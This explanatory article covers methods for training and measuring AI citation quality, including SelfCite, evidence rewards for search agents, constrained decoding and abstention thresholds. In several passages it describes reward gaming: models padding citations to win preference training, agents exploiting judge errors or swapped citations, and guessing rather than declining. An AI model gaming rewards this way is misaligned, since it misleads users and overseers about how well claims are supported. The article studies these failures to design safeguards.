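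The reward does not penalize citing too much. In the Harrow Bridge example, citing all three passages means that software removes all of them. If the statement's probability without any passages were 0.008, the reward would be log(0.50 / 0.008), or 4.14, slightly more than for citing [2] alone. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens when choosing among the ten.

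Training needed a further safeguard, because the preferred answers had slightly longer citations and the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. When the original answer cited fewer sentences, the researchers added random nearby sentences to its citations until the two had equal length. The model then couldn't use length to tell the answers apart. On HotpotQA, this made a large difference:

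| Training data | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Equal lengths | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Unequal lengths | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |

Without the safeguard, training made the citations worse. Even with it, the problem returned when the researchers used more data. With 8,000 pairs, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell to 64.4.

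SelfCite's reward measures whether a passage influenced the model's output, which is closer to faithfulness than to support. If passage [2] led the model to generate the unsupported claim that the Harrow Bridge is the busiest in the country, removing [2] would make that claim less likely, so the citation could receive a high reward. A correct citation can also receive a low reward if the model learned the fact in training or another passage repeats it, because the statement stays probable without the cited text. Since the method changes only the citation, it can't fix a statement that no passage supports.

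### Rewards for research agents

An agent that searches the web can learn to produce correct answers by shortcuts, and, as Khan and Bhuyan's tests suggest, rewarding correct answers alone does little for its citations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for evidence. A language model first breaks each training question into simple facts that the agent has to establish, with placeholders for the names it must find. After the agent answers, a judge model applies three tests to each fact:

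- The answer must name every person, place or thing that the fact involves.
- The pages that the answer cites must fully support the fact.
- A chain of other supported facts must connect it to the final answer.

The evidence score S is the share of facts that pass all three. The total reward also depends on A, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Reward = 0.7A + 0.3A × (S / S_max)

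S_max is the highest evidence score among several attempts at the same question. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.7 if it has no supported facts and 0.85 if its evidence score is half of S_max. A wrong answer gets nothing, regardless of its citations. When the researchers gave the evidence reward to wrong answers too, a smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

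They compared versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all of them had answered correctly. Each question had an average of 10.1 facts:

| Training | Facts with all names given | Facts supported by cited pages | Supported facts linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for answers and evidence | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

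Rewarding only correct answers reduced the number of supported facts, and the evidence reward more than reversed the loss. Accuracy on BrowseComp was also higher with the evidence reward, at 24.8% compared with 18.9%. The best agent still left about a third of the facts unsupported.

The judge compares each fact with all the cited pages together. An agent could swap the citations for the Harrow Bridge's opening date and its traffic figure and still earn the full evidence reward. Citing more pages would also make passing easier, so Zhang, Lv and colleagues counted at most the first 20. They checked 164 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 95.1%, but those verdicts were on answers the agent wrote before reinforcement learning. An agent trained on a judge's approval may learn to exploit mistakes that were rare before training.

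*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) checks each claim against its own citation. Its citation reward keeps support and validity separate:

Citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × validity

A model judge compares each claim with the snippet it cites and gives an F1 score for support. Validity is the share of cited identifiers that a search returned. The citation reward makes up only a tenth of the total reward, and support can contribute at most 0.06 out of 1. Developers can turn off the support judge, in which case the citation reward measures only validity.

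The judge's instructions also determine what the agent learns. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the prompt for citation precision accepts a snippet that supports "some key points" of a statement, so a citation that supports only half of a sentence can get full credit, as it can under LongBench-Cite's precision score. A separate recall prompt gives zero to factual claims with no citation, which encourages the agent to cite more but doesn't make the precision test stricter.

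Models learn formal citation rules much faster than they learn to ground claims. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained a model to write peer reviews with a citation reward that checked whether the markers matched the reference list and whether the list had duplicate or misnumbered entries. The reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps, then settled just below 0.8. Factual grounding improved mainly over the next 700 steps. A rising citation reward can therefore reflect more consistent markers and reference lists without any improvement in support.

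### Taking the claim's words from the source

Every method so far lets the model write the claim freely. *Guidance*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, controls the claim itself during decoding. It turns the documents into a pool of facts, each divided into a beginning (the prefix) and an ending (the tail). As the model writes, the software checks its upcoming words against the prefixes. If they match one, the software replaces them with the stored fact and adds its citation.

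For the Harrow Bridge, the prefix could be "In 2010 the Harrow Bridge carried" and the tail "about 160,000 vehicles a day". If the model were about to write that the bridge now carries 160,000 vehicles a day, a successful match would restore the year and the past tense. *Guidance* replaces the faulty claim with the exact sentence, whereas FullCite would have left the claim and shown the sentence beside it.

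The method needs no training and raised citation F1 on LongBench-Cite by 11.2% over the best earlier systems. Its benefit depends on finding the right match. If the model were about to describe traffic in 2020, a loose match could replace its sentence with the 2010 figure, which would be well supported but wrong for the answer. When nothing matches, the model's own words remain, so the guarantee covers only the parts of an answer that came from the pool.

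Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, went further and used no language model to write the article. Their system placed second in the fact-checking competition, one place ahead of Truong and Tian's. For every source, it writes one sentence made up of "According to", the name of the website, a sentence copied from the page, and the page's address. It then adds fixed opening and closing sentences.

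The system starts with the first usable sentence on each page and prompts Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to judge whether the page supports it. The competition used the same model and prompt for scoring. If the sentence fails this check, the system tries the next one, and if every sentence fails, it uses the first one anyway.

| Measure | Galat and Rizoiu | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 0.299 | 0.671 |
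| Citation recall | 0.299 | 0.671 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.996 | 0.563 |
| Agreement with the professionals' article | 0.341 | 0.278 |
| Mean | 0.484 | 0.546 |

A precision of 0.299 is strangely low for a system that copies its evidence word for word, because a page should support a sentence taken from it. Some copied sentences may have been fragments, menus, headers or other page elements, and formatting errors may have lowered the score somewhat. But most of the shortfall probably comes from the judge, which rejected many sentences that contained hedges or reported someone else's words. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often the citations would have misled a reader.

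Fixed frames lose most of what makes a generated answer useful. The system could copy the Harrow Bridge's opening date and traffic count, but it couldn't state that the bridge was 78 years old when the traffic was counted. It also couldn't explain why two sources disagree, or leave out a source that adds nothing. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their templates don't produce the fluent prose that fact-checking journalism needs.

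The competition's scoring did not reflect this loss. When a model with 30 billion parameters wrote the whole article, the mean score fell by 0.070 on 50 test items, partly because the model made formatting errors in its citations. *Guidance* loses less because the model can still write the connecting sentences, but those sentences contain the comparisons and conclusions that most need checking.

### Declining to cite

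When no passage supports a claim, the system should give no citation. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner of their competition achieved its much higher precision by omitting unsupported citations. Their own system cited almost every source it received, while the winner cited only 56%. They propose testing this by deleting every citation the judge rejects, but they did not run the test.

A system can decide when to decline by weighing the two possible mistakes. Let s be the probability that a citation supports its claim, b the benefit of showing a good citation, and c the harm of showing a bad one. Showing the citation is worthwhile if:

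s × b > (1 − s) × c, or s > c / (b + c)

If a bad citation does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the system should cite only when s is above 0.8. citeformer's default threshold of 0.5 is right if the harm and the good are equal, and its stricter threshold of 0.7 is right if the harm is a little over twice the good. These calculations assume that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, which a developer would have to test on graded examples.

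Removing the citation isn't enough if the claim itself is doubtful. For the question about heavy lorries, a good answer would be: "The passages don't say whether the bridge is safe for heavy lorries. A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of its hangers [3]." This admits the gap and still gives the reader the relevant evidence. The developer has to exempt the first sentence from the entailment check and any rule requiring citations, because no passage states what the retrieval set lacks.

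The usual measures don't penalize answers that say very little. Suppose an answer has three cited sentences, two with full support and one with none. TREC's weighted precision and recall are both 2/3. Deleting the bad citation raises precision to 1 and leaves recall at 2/3, while deleting the whole sentence raises both to 1. Deleting one of the good sentences as well would leave both at 1, so a system can get perfect scores while giving the reader very little information. To detect this, a developer needs to measure coverage as well as support.

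Training can discourage abstention too. Under the reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, an agent gets zero whether it says it can't find the answer or guesses wrongly, so it never loses reward by guessing. A small reward for declining would change that, but if it were too large, the agent could learn to decline questions it could have answered.
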